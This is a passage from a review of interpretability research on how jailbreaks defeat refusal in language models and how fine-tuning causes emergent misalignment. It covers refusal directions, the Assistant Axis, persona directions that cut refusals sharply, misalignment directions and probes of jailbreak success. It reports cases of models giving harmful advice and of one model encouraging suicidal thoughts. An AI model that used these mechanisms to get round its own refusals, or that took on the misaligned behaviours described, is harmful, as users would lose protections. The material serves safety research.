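Persona framing resembles jailbreak B in the toy model, where h stays high and r falls. Code obfuscation resembles jailbreak A, where a fall in h lowers r. Semantic rewriting fits neither, because the refusal signal remained active and the model still answered. That should not happen if all refusal passes through that signal. Either the direction at this layer is not the one that determines the response, or something later overrides it. Patching could distinguish these possibilities, but the comparison only measured projections without restoring them. It also used only one attack from each family.

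The earlier study of jailbreak vectors hypothesized that jailbreaks work by making a request seem less harmful. These results fit that hypothesis for rewriting and obfuscation attacks but not for persona framing. The earlier study also measured its harmfulness direction at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal, so some of the fall it attributed to harmfulness may have been a fall in refusal. The falls were mostly smaller when the study averaged the direction over all the tokens of a request, which is consistent with this explanation.

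The separation also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge most between layers 20 and 28. Two studies of the same model could therefore disagree about whether there is one direction or two only because they examined different layers.

During the reply, the harmfulness signal reappeared even for attacks that had suppressed it in the prompt. Chua and colleagues infer that the model recognises what it is writing too late to change course. But they found the reply's harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so the signal may only reflect that the text is harmful. When they trained models to activate both directions together on harmful inputs, attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often. The training also included explicit refusals, so the improvement does not show that weak coupling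 caused the original failures.

### The Assistant Axis

Persona attacks suggest another internal quantity, the character the model is playing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped such characters in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in every role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the responses that stayed in character.

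They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The first component ran from fantastical characters to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants, and it was very similar in all three models. The model's default persona lay near the professional end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default persona minus the average over the roles. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

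Steering away from the Assistant made the models more willing to adopt other identities, and the axis also affected how often persona jailbreaks succeeded. Ordinary conversations could also move a model along the axis. Coding and practical questions kept models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature made them drift. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, a Llama model drifted away from the Assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

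Lu and colleagues reduced such failures with activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection onto the axis leaves the normal range. Suppose the axis is (0.6, 0.8) and the lower limit is 4. The activation (5, −2) has a projection of 1.4, so capping adds 2.6 units of the axis and gives (6.56, 0.08). The activation (4, 3) already has a projection of 4.8, so capping leaves it unchanged, whereas steering would move both activations. A conditional correction can therefore avoid some of the side effects of steering, as long as harmless conversations stay within the range.

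### Persona and refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, asked whether persona determines if a model expresses refusal. They built a "compliant persona" direction in a Llama and a Qwen model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, by comparing instructions to answer fully with instructions to be evasive. At layer 20, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Both directions were also nearly at right angles to the models' Assistant Axis, so becoming compliant is not the same as leaving the Assistant persona.

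Adding the persona direction at layer 20 reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. Most of the lost refusals did not become useful answers. Zhong and Li classified 42.2% of the responses as harmful and 56.2% as degenerate, which usually meant incoherent or off-topic. They then tried to restore refusal by ablating the persona direction or by adding the refusal direction:

| Intervention | Refusals in Llama | Refusals in Qwen |
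|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| … and persona ablated at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| … and persona ablated at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| … and persona ablated at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| … and persona ablated at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| … and a random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| … and refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
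| … and refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| … and refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |

Zhong and Li conclude that persona acts on refusal late in the network, after the model has computed the refusal signal. Their most striking results, from ablating the persona direction at layers 18 and 20, do not establish this. Ablating at layer 20 removes what the experimenters just added there, so refusal was bound to return unless it also depended on the model's original persona component. Ablating at layer 18 could not have undone the addition, because it happens earlier in the network. The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative because they show that part of the effect still depends on the persona direction a few layers after the addition.

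Adding refusal at layer 14 also did not clearly fail. Llama refused only 2.6% of requests by keyword matching, and Llama Guard marked 98.1% of responses as unsafe. But the responses contained almost no harmful information. A grader that scored leaked harmful information from 0 to 3 gave an average of 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the unaltered model. Early steering may have prevented useful answers without producing recognisable refusals.

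The small cosine similarities also don't rule out direct cancellation. The experimenters added the persona direction at three times a reference length, so at a similarity of −0.18 it moves an activation 0.54 reference lengths against refusal, and at −0.28 it moves it 0.84. Whether that is enough to cancel refusal depends on the size of the original refusal signal, which they did not report. The evasive instructions used to build the persona direction included explicit orders to refuse, so some overlap with refusal is unsurprising.

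The experiment shows that a strong artificial push along one direction can suppress refusal. Zhong and Li used only plain harmful requests, so their results do not show whether any jailbreak works this way. Testing this for persona jailbreaks would require measuring how far an actual attack moves the model along the persona direction and then reversing only that movement.

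## Experiments on models made misaligned by fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment should be the easiest failure to explain globally, because all of a fine-tuned model's misaligned answers follow the same training run, whereas each jailbreak is a different prompt and may affect a model in its own way. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security data, misalignment rates rose to between 17% and 35%. Fine-tuning on harmless data from the same domains gave rates of at most 0.4%, so the harmful training must have contributed to nearly every misaligned answer. A single explanation could cover all these answers if the training contributed to them by changing one internal quantity.

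Fine-tuning experiments allow a cleaner comparison than jailbreak studies because researchers can ask a model the same question before and after fine-tuning, so that only the weights differ.

### One direction in several models

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice, after which 18.8% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. At each of the model's 48 layers, they computed the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to the original chat model's activations at a single middle layer caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned.

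The researchers tested ablation on a lighter version of the same fine-tune, which used nine adapters instead of 336. Adapters are small sets of trainable weights added to a model while its own weights stay fixed. The lighter model gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. Ablating each layer's own direction reduced this to 0%, and ablating a single direction reduced it to about 1%.

Soligo and colleagues also ablated the same single direction in a different model, which had 336 adapters that they had trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. The share of misaligned answers fell from 20.2% to 4.5%. Although the direction comes from the text of the answers, it does more than indicate that an answer is harmful, because ablating a mere indicator would not have prevented harmful answers. The direction controls most of the misalignment in both models, though about a fifth of the sports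 model's misaligned answers remained.

### What the adapters learned

The direction that controls misalignment need not be the one that fine-tuning wrote into the model. Soligo and colleagues could compare the two because the simplest kind of adapter makes a change that is easy to read:

x′ = x + (a·z)b

Here x is an activation in the residual stream, z is an activation inside the layer's MLP, and training sets the vectors a and b. The vector a determines when and how strongly the adapter acts, and b is the direction it adds. One such adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment, so b must be a direction that produces it. Yet the cosine similarity between b and the difference-in-means direction at the same layer was only 0.04.

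With a cosine similarity of 0.04, b and the difference-in-means direction are nearly at right angles, though two random directions would typically be even closer to it. Removing the difference-in-means component from b takes away only 0.16% of b's squared length, but it reduced misalignment by 30%. Removing the same direction from the whole residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%, and removing it at every layer reduced misalignment by 98%.

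Soligo and colleagues suggest two explanations, which may both be true. The two directions may share an important component but differ in many unimportant ones. They may also have similar effects later in the network. When the researchers steered along each direction separately, the changes in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42. Two nearly perpendicular directions can belong to one mechanism, as with the refusal directions that weakened each other in later layers.

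Soligo and colleagues also built separate difference-in-means directions from misaligned answers about gender, medicine and finance. The similarity of these directions to the general direction ranged from 0.65 to 0.95. Steering along the gender direction made every misaligned answer sexist. That direction may combine general misalignment with the topic of gender, so the result does not establish a separate mechanism for sexism.

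The adapters give better evidence that the misalignment has separate parts. In the nine-adapter model, the researchers tested whether the strengths a·z could distinguish medical from non-medical answers and aligned from misaligned ones. The best classifier reached only 69% accuracy, but the adapters it relied on differed by task. Two were specific to medical misalignment, while six were informative about misalignment on other subjects. Steering with each group separately supported this division. A single training run on one kind of data had therefore produced both misalignment specific to medicine and broader misalignment.

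### Attention heads that three models share

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components that move activations along the misalignment direction. They fine-tuned three versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they patched the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model's activations along that version's misalignment direction.

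Of 368 heads, three ranked among the top five in all three models. If the top fives had been random, the expected number of heads common to all three would have been about 0.001. Haseeb and Tahir then did the reverse and replaced the top five heads' outputs in each misaligned model with those of the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
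|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This experiment comes closer to testing mediation than ablation does, because it restores each head to its value before fine-tuning instead of setting it to zero. The heads account for about three quarters of the misalignment in two of the models, but only two fifths in the medical one. The experiment used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. The three models also started from the same model, and fine-tuning may tend to act through the same heads of a network whatever it teaches.

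### Training data in a different form

The medical, financial and sports datasets all contain bad answers to requests for advice, so the agreement between these models could reflect their similar training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison and included the insecure code that first revealed emergent misalignment. In Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter open model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial training had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical and insecure-code training had an average of −0.04.

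The ablation results differed even more. The medical version of Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

The increase shows that a correction that works in one misaligned model can make another worse. It is unexpected, because removing a direction at right angles to the medical one should leave the medical one almost unchanged. Perhaps the insecure-code direction carries something that was restraining misalignment in the medical model. The comparison doesn't include a random direction, so disturbing that layer in other ways might also have raised the rate.

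Li and colleagues traced part of the difference to format. They rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks with the same content, and insecure code as advice. In their tests, which also included a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, switching the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. In Qwen, the directions from the original and rewritten medical data had a similarity of only 0.46.

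These results are evidence against a single misalignment direction shared by all fine-tuned models. A more modest global explanation is still possible, in which each model has its own direction that accounts for its failures. But ablating the medical model's direction removed only 71% of its misaligned answers.

### A latent for toxic characters

A difference-in-means direction has no meaning beyond the two sets of answers that produced it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers looked for quantities that people can interpret. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. They then ran the original model and the fine-tuned copies on 44 questions and used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to compare their middle-layer activations.

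The researchers ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen and took the top 1,000. They then steered the original model along each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. The toxic persona latent had the strongest effect, although it ranked only tenth by increase in activity. Steering against it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

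Six of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm or something close to it, such as satire, scathing reviews, understatement and mock advice on what not to do. The remaining three respond to fiction or first-person narrative. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including some who would give bad advice. Strengthening such a character makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable. It also changes the model's behaviour on subjects such as crime, power and people, because the character has opinions about those too.

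Different latents produced different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering along the toxic persona latent led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, whereas steering along a satire latent did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated the sarcasm latents more, and models trained on subtly wrong advice activated the understatement latent. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single latent. The toxic persona latent is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change, even though it controls misbehaviour more strongly than any other single latent.

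Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in their four open models. They steered along 25 to 39 promising latents in each, and a fifth of these caused misalignment. Latents drawn at random from those whose activity had risen most almost never did. The size of the rise did not predict how well a latent steered, which agrees with the toxic persona latent's tenth place.

A latent's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict its ability to reduce it. The latents that produced the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently suppress it in the fine-tuned versions. These latents are sufficient to produce misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned models evidently did not depend on them. In Llama, by contrast, strengthening a latent that is associated with the assistant role and that fine-tuning had weakened reduced misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. As with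 jailbreak D in the toy model, more than one repair may be enough, so a successful repair doesn't identify a unique cause.

### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens a character, the model must already represent that character. Researchers can test this with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that represent traits such as evil or sycophancy. They find each vector by comparing the model's activations when it is instructed to show the trait and when it is instructed to show the opposite. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual mind in a language model, calls persona vectors "gateway features" because they change behaviour in almost every context.

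*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these vectors appear within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining. The vector for evil reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning depends on such a subspace. The original 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 first wrote responses under neutral instructions. Nadaf then ran the model over each response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The response was identical both times, so any difference in activations over its tokens came from the description of the speaker.

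From these differences, Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including medicine and code. The subspaces overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random subspaces of the same size. Nadaf fixed the shared subspace in advance and then removed or added it at different stages:

| Intervention | Effect on misaligned answers | Effect of a random control |
|---|---|---|
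| Removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% fell to 0.0% | fell to 27.5% |
| Removed only while the fine-tuned model answered | 36% fewer | 1.6% more |
| Added to the original model | 0% rose to 45.4% | no misalignment |

The last result rose steadily with the strength of the intervention, and at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. Nadaf found the subspace before using any misaligned version of the model, so the subspace cannot be a by-product of fine-tuning. This makes the result stronger than one based on a direction extracted after fine-tuning.

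The prevention result is hard to interpret because the model trained without the subspace also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data. It scored 0.000 for following the trained behaviour, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary fine-tuned model. Nadaf had required a loss of no more than 5 percentage points. The intervention may have kept the model from learning to play a bad character, in which case there was nothing to spread to other subjects. The score can't show whether this happened, because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result.

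The random control also matched only the number of dimensions removed, not how much of the model's activity they carried. Removing dimensions that carry more activity would probably disrupt training more. Nadaf did rule out the subspace's overlap with the model's Assistant Axis as the explanation. The average cosine similarity was 0.565, but removing only the part of the subspace at right angles to that axis still reduced misalignment to zero.

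The middle row of the table matters most for explaining answers. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%). The model may therefore need the subspace to acquire the misaligned tendency but not rely mainly on it to produce misaligned answers.

Soligo and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment in a fine-tuned version of the same base model, but they derived their direction from the misaligned model's answers. Nadaf derived the subspace from the original model and intervened at only three layers. Fine-tuning may have added other routes to misaligned answers, or Nadaf's intervention may have been weaker. Nadaf's experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

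All of Nadaf's measurements come from one model, and its answers did not show the usual contrast between training on insecure code and training on the same code presented as teaching material. The versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The subspace may work differently in models where the intent behind the training data has a clearer effect.

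### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A model could learn to give bad medical advice and behave well otherwise. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up by Soligo, Turner and others, presented at ICLR 2026, that compared this narrow solution with the general one, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned. The general solution was much easier to reach on measures of efficiency and stability. This would explain why ordinary training produces broad misalignment although the model could fit the data without it.

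Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning rate schedule could lead training to a narrow solution, in which the model learns the financial advice but stays aligned on other topics. Among runs that had learned the advice about equally well, they found none that stayed much better aligned on other topics. They tested only one model and one dataset, and narrow solutions may still exist that these schedules don't reach.

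Fine-tuning can also remove misalignment quickly. OpenAI's researchers took a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. One would expect health advice to reverse misalignment caused by insecure code if both kinds of training act on something shared.

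Rao and colleagues urge caution about such reversals. In their experiments, a few aligned examples also seemed to realign a model at once, and further harmful training no longer misaligned it. Differences in response length explained much of this. After they equalised the lengths, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Nadaf notes that the length difference came from the aligned answers that Rao and colleagues generated themselves, so it need not affect other studies. Their result also doesn't cast doubt on emergent misalignment itself, since the models still became misaligned even with equal lengths.

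The persona explanation predicts that fine-tuning on text about villains will cause misalignment too, but the evidence is mixed. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful latents, and many of these were about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on them produced little misalignment except where it also made the model incoherent. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced misalignment rates of up to 10.4%, so the effect of the content depends on its form.

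Zhang and colleagues caused broad misalignment by fine-tuning on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site, so human authorship does not seem to prevent it. The most downvoted answers had a larger effect, but the most upvoted ones also caused some misalignment. The effect of the upvoted answers is hard to explain by bad characters alone.

### Eight kinds of misaligned behaviour

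The studies so far mostly reduce misalignment to one percentage, which suits a search for one direction but could make different failures look alike. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, for 104 combinations, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data.

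For each behaviour, they measured the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is a shift of 0.5. They then asked whether the eight shifts move together. Principal component analysis divides their variation into components with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the effective dimensionality is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²)

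This measure equals 1 if a single component explains all the variation and 8 if all eight contribute equally. The first component explained 77.5% of the variation, which alone would give 1 / 0.775² = 1.66. Including the others lowers it to 1.63. When the researchers shuffled the behaviour labels, the measure rose to 7.38.

Domingues and colleagues found that the eight behaviours mostly rise together after subtracting each dataset's average profile from its results. The subtraction removed the differences between datasets, including any tendency for insecure code to cause one kind of misbehaviour and bad medical advice another. The result therefore mainly reflects variation between models trained on the same data, so it is weaker support for a single underlying cause than it looks.

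Across these models, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for the least susceptible, Qwen3.8 27B, to 0.565 for the most susceptible, Ministral 3 14B. The first component may largely reflect how susceptible each model is to fine-tuning. Many different mechanisms could produce that pattern if a model susceptible to one is susceptible to all of them. An effective dimensionality near 1 therefore doesn't show that each model has a single misalignment direction.

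The second component explained 9.8% of the variation and consisted mostly of deception, and the third explained 4.1% and consisted mostly of help with weapons of mass destruction. Although these shares are modest, the components matter for particular models. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions. In 68% of the pairs, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the standard questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

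A direction that researchers find and test with the standard questions may therefore miss part of what fine-tuning changed. Ablating it could bring the rate of misaligned answers to those questions close to zero while leaving deception or discrimination in place. The ablation studies by Soligo and colleagues and by Li and colleagues used the standard questions, so they don't rule this out.

### The disposition and the single answer

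Even a perfect misalignment direction might explain only the model's disposition, its general tendency to give misaligned answers. A model that gives misaligned answers 20% of the time uses the same weights for every answer, so something other than the weights must differ between its misaligned answers and the rest.

Suppose fine-tuning adds a constant d to a model's tendency to answer harmfully, and each question adds q, which depends on how much it invites a harmful answer. The model answers harmfully if d + q is above 1. Fine-tuning raises d from 0 to 0.7. A question about making money quickly (q = 0.5) then totals 1.2 and gets a harmful answer, while a request to summarise a passage of mathematics (q = 0.1) totals 0.8 and gets a normal one.

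Setting d back to 0 would have prevented the harmful answer, so d is a but-for cause of it. d explains why this model answered harmfully when the original model would not have, but not why it answered one question harmfully and the other normally, because d is the same in both cases. Explaining the two different answers requires q. This is again the difference between type and token causation, and the right explanation depends on which comparison the researcher is making.

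Real models vary similarly from question to question. The misalignment rate of Nadaf's fine-tuned model ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) notes that a model can answer an open question about a risky investment with a plausible but harmful recommendation. Few harmful answers to a request to summarise mathematics would make sense.

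The original model's activations partly predict which prompts will get misaligned answers after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the answers to each question would be afterwards, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activation space. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged scores within groups of up to 20 similarly distant prompts, so the results for single prompts are probably much harder to predict.

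Li and colleagues then added a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions, leaving the meaning unchanged. They made 200 variants, sampled 30 answers to each, and reported that the average harmfulness score had a spread of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. If the spread is the gap between the highest and lowest averages, chance accounts for a good part of it. With a standard deviation of 30 points between single answers, 200 averages of 30 answers each would typically span about 30 points even if the added tokens had no effect.

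The remaining spread directly tests what a misalignment direction explains, because the model and the question's meaning are fixed. Li and colleagues checked whether variants with larger projections onto the direction got more harmful answers. The rank correlation was 0.69 in one model, 0.34 in another and −0.06 in a third. They then fitted a new direction to predict harmfulness from the original model's activations, which gave higher correlations, of 0.53 to 0.75. These are also correlations between group averages. The direction that best separates misaligned from aligned answers is therefore not always the one that best predicts which wording will produce misaligned answers.

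The toxic persona latent can become more active without the model giving misaligned answers. When OpenAI's researchers mixed bad data into otherwise good training data, the latent became more active with as little as 5% bad examples, but none of the model's answers at that level counted as misaligned. Developers can therefore use the latent as a warning that a model is changing, but not to identify which answers are misaligned.

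Haseeb and Tahir's results for individual prompts show how far a single case can depart from the average. For each of nine prompts, they compared the probabilities each model gave to a fixed aligned answer and a fixed misaligned answer. Returning the three shared heads to their original outputs made the misaligned answer less probable relative to the aligned one on eight prompts. On the ninth, it made the misaligned answer relatively more probable in all three models, so the heads that promote misalignment on average were suppressing it on that prompt.

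## Tests of whether a shared direction fits the individual case

An average can hide cases that show the opposite effect, as it did with the shared attention heads. Researchers have looked for such exceptions by testing probes on jailbreak types missing from the training data and by counting the prompts on which steering has the reverse of its intended effect.

### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

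Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, asked whether the same internal signals accompany success in different kinds of attack. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, which makes 10,500 attempts. They report 10,800, and the other 300 may be the unaltered requests. They ran the attempts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and used an automatic grader to decide which had succeeded. The typical method worked 2% of the time on the smallest Llama model, and the best method worked 14% of the time. On Ministral, the typical method worked 26% of the time and the best worked over 90% of the time.

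For each model, they trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak attempt would succeed, whereas most of the probes and directions described so far separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On attack methods that were in the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for Ministral and the two Llama models, and at least 70% of the time for Qwen and Gemma.

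Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attack methods, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, many probes did worse than chance, and few exceeded 80%. Small neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries, also did poorly. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different attacks exploit different features of the model.

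Part of the gap may arise simply because the probes recognise which method was used. If one method succeeds 80% of the time and another 20%, a probe that only recognises the method can predict success with 80% accuracy, even though it has no information about why one attempt worked and another with the same method failed. Recognising the method doesn't help when the probe has never seen that method before. Measuring accuracy separately within each familiar method would show how much the probes relied on recognising the method.

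Accuracy can also understate what a probe has learned about a new attack method. Suppose a probe gives four prompts scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and predicts success only for scores above 0.5. If the first three attempts succeeded, the probe is right about one of the four, which is below chance. But every success scored higher than the failure, so the probe's AUROC is 1 and only its threshold is wrong. Accuracy below chance therefore doesn't show that the signal reverses from one attack to another.

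Ministral was the exception, with consistently better predictions for new attack methods. Kirch and colleagues describe it as a model without explicit safety fine-tuning. Perhaps it has fewer separate defences for attacks to defeat, so their success depends on something they have in common. But attacks also succeeded much more often on Ministral, so its probes had more successes to learn from. Training every model's probes on the same number of successes would help distinguish these explanations.

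The probes did find features with some influence on behaviour. Using them to guide changes to the models' activations raised or lowered how often the models complied with 100 plain harmful requests, as predicted, and the neural-network probes had larger effects than the linear ones. But these requests contained no jailbreak, so the experiment shows that the probes can be used to control compliance, but doesn't show how any jailbreak succeeded. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature.

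### Why steering can transfer when prediction does not

The toy model shows how these results can be true even though a steering vector from one family of jailbreaks restores refusal in others. As before, the refusal signal is r = h − c, and the model refuses if r is above 1. Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on prompts that apply pressure. In these prompts h is always 3, so the probe can learn to predict that the jailbreak succeeds whenever c is above 2.

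| Prompt | h | c | r | Response | Probe's prediction | With 2 added to r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong pressure | 3 | 3 | 0 | answers | answers | refuses (r = 2) |
| Mild pressure | 3 | 1 | 2 | refuses | refuses | refuses (r = 4) |
| Strong disguise | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | answers | refuses | refuses (r = 2.5) |
| Mild disguise | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | refuses | refuses | refuses (r = 4.5) |

The probe is right about both pressure prompts but predicts that every disguise will fail. If most disguises succeed, its accuracy on them will be below chance. Adding 2 to r restores refusal on both successful jailbreaks.

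A probe that used r would have been right about all four prompts. But r is always 3 − c in the training data, so the two carry the same information there, and the data give no basis for choosing r over c. Poor prediction on new attacks is therefore evidence that the probes did not find a refusal signal shared by all the attacks, but only weaker evidence that no such signal exists.

The two kinds of study also made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues built their vectors by comparing jailbreaks with plain requests. Such a vector will include whatever successful and failed jailbreaks have in common, which can't help a probe tell them apart. They tested the vectors only on jailbreaks that had worked, so the tests couldn't show whether the vectors predict success. The models and prompts also differed, which may account for some of the disagreement. A direct comparison would take a vector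 that restores refusal on a new attack family and check whether projections onto it also distinguish that family's successes from its failures.

### How well a steering vector fits its own examples

A difference-in-means vector is an average, so researchers can check how closely it matches each of the examples behind it. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did this for 36 behaviours in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, including a preference for immediate rewards and a willingness to manipulate people. For each behaviour, Braun took 250 multiple-choice questions and appended first the answer that shows the behaviour and then the answer that doesn't. The difference in activations for question i is Δᵢ, and the steering vector s is the mean of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the two:

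agreement = (1/N) × [cos(Δ₁, s) + … + cos(Δ_N, s)]

Suppose two questions give the differences (5, 0) and (4, 3). Their mean is (4.5, 1.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each, so the agreement is 0.95. If two more questions give the differences (0, 5) and (−3, −4), the mean becomes (1.5, 1), the four cosine similarities are 0.83, 1.00, 0.55 and −0.94, and the agreement falls to 0.36. For the fourth question, steering along the mean pushes the activation almost directly away from the answer it is meant to favour.

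Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Both correlations were statistically significant. Steering also worked better when activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the steering vector.

Braun's data on vector lengths allow a rough estimate of the agreement. If all the differences have the same length, the agreement equals the length of s divided by that length (1.80/5 = 0.36 in the example), because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, which implies an agreement of roughly 0.5. For the hardest, it was more than four times as long, which implies an agreement of less than 0.25. With 250 unrelated differences the agreement would be about 0.06, so the worst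 vectors probably still capture something shared. But an agreement of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so even the best vectors fit the typical example only loosely.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, reports that steering moved the model's preference the wrong way on about a third of test questions. The share ranged from 3% for one behaviour to 50% for another.

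Braun also made seven vectors for each behaviour, each from a different style of training prompt. The vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but their average effects were similar, and a behaviour that was easy to steer with one was usually easy to steer with the others. Their effects on individual questions were much less alike. For some pairs of prompt styles these effects were even negatively correlated, so one vector tended to work well on the questions where the other worked badly.

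Agreement is a property of a whole behaviour, so it indicates roughly how many exceptions to expect but not which prompts they will be. The evidence also comes from one model answering multiple-choice questions, and it is correlational. Braun suggests that high agreement and successful steering may both result from the model representing a behaviour along a single direction.

Steering can also fail to control behaviour when the changes it makes inside the model are consistent. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fixed the strength of each steering method in advance and then altered the prompts. Unlike Braun's measure of consistency, the one used here compares the changes that steering itself produces on different inputs. In one case these changes stayed well aligned with each other after the prompts were altered, but steering no longer controlled the answers.

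Their results for the smaller Llama 2 chat model show how much the prompt matters. Steering towards refusal raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.65 to 0.77. With a role instruction added to the prompt, the probability was 0.80, but encoding the prompt in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, lowered it to 0.51. The Base64 result may not be good evidence about steering, since a model that couldn't read the question would score about the same by guessing between two options. Role instructions are a more informative test, and they lowered the probability from 0.78 to 0.67 when the same method steered the model against hallucination.

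### Prompts that move the wrong way

When steering backfires on a prompt, the steering vector itself may be the cause. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, trace the problem to a small part of the vector to which the model is unusually sensitive. They found this part by computing the curvature of a loss that measures how well steering works and looking for directions in which a tiny change to the vector has a large effect. The size and sign of the effect vary from prompt to prompt.

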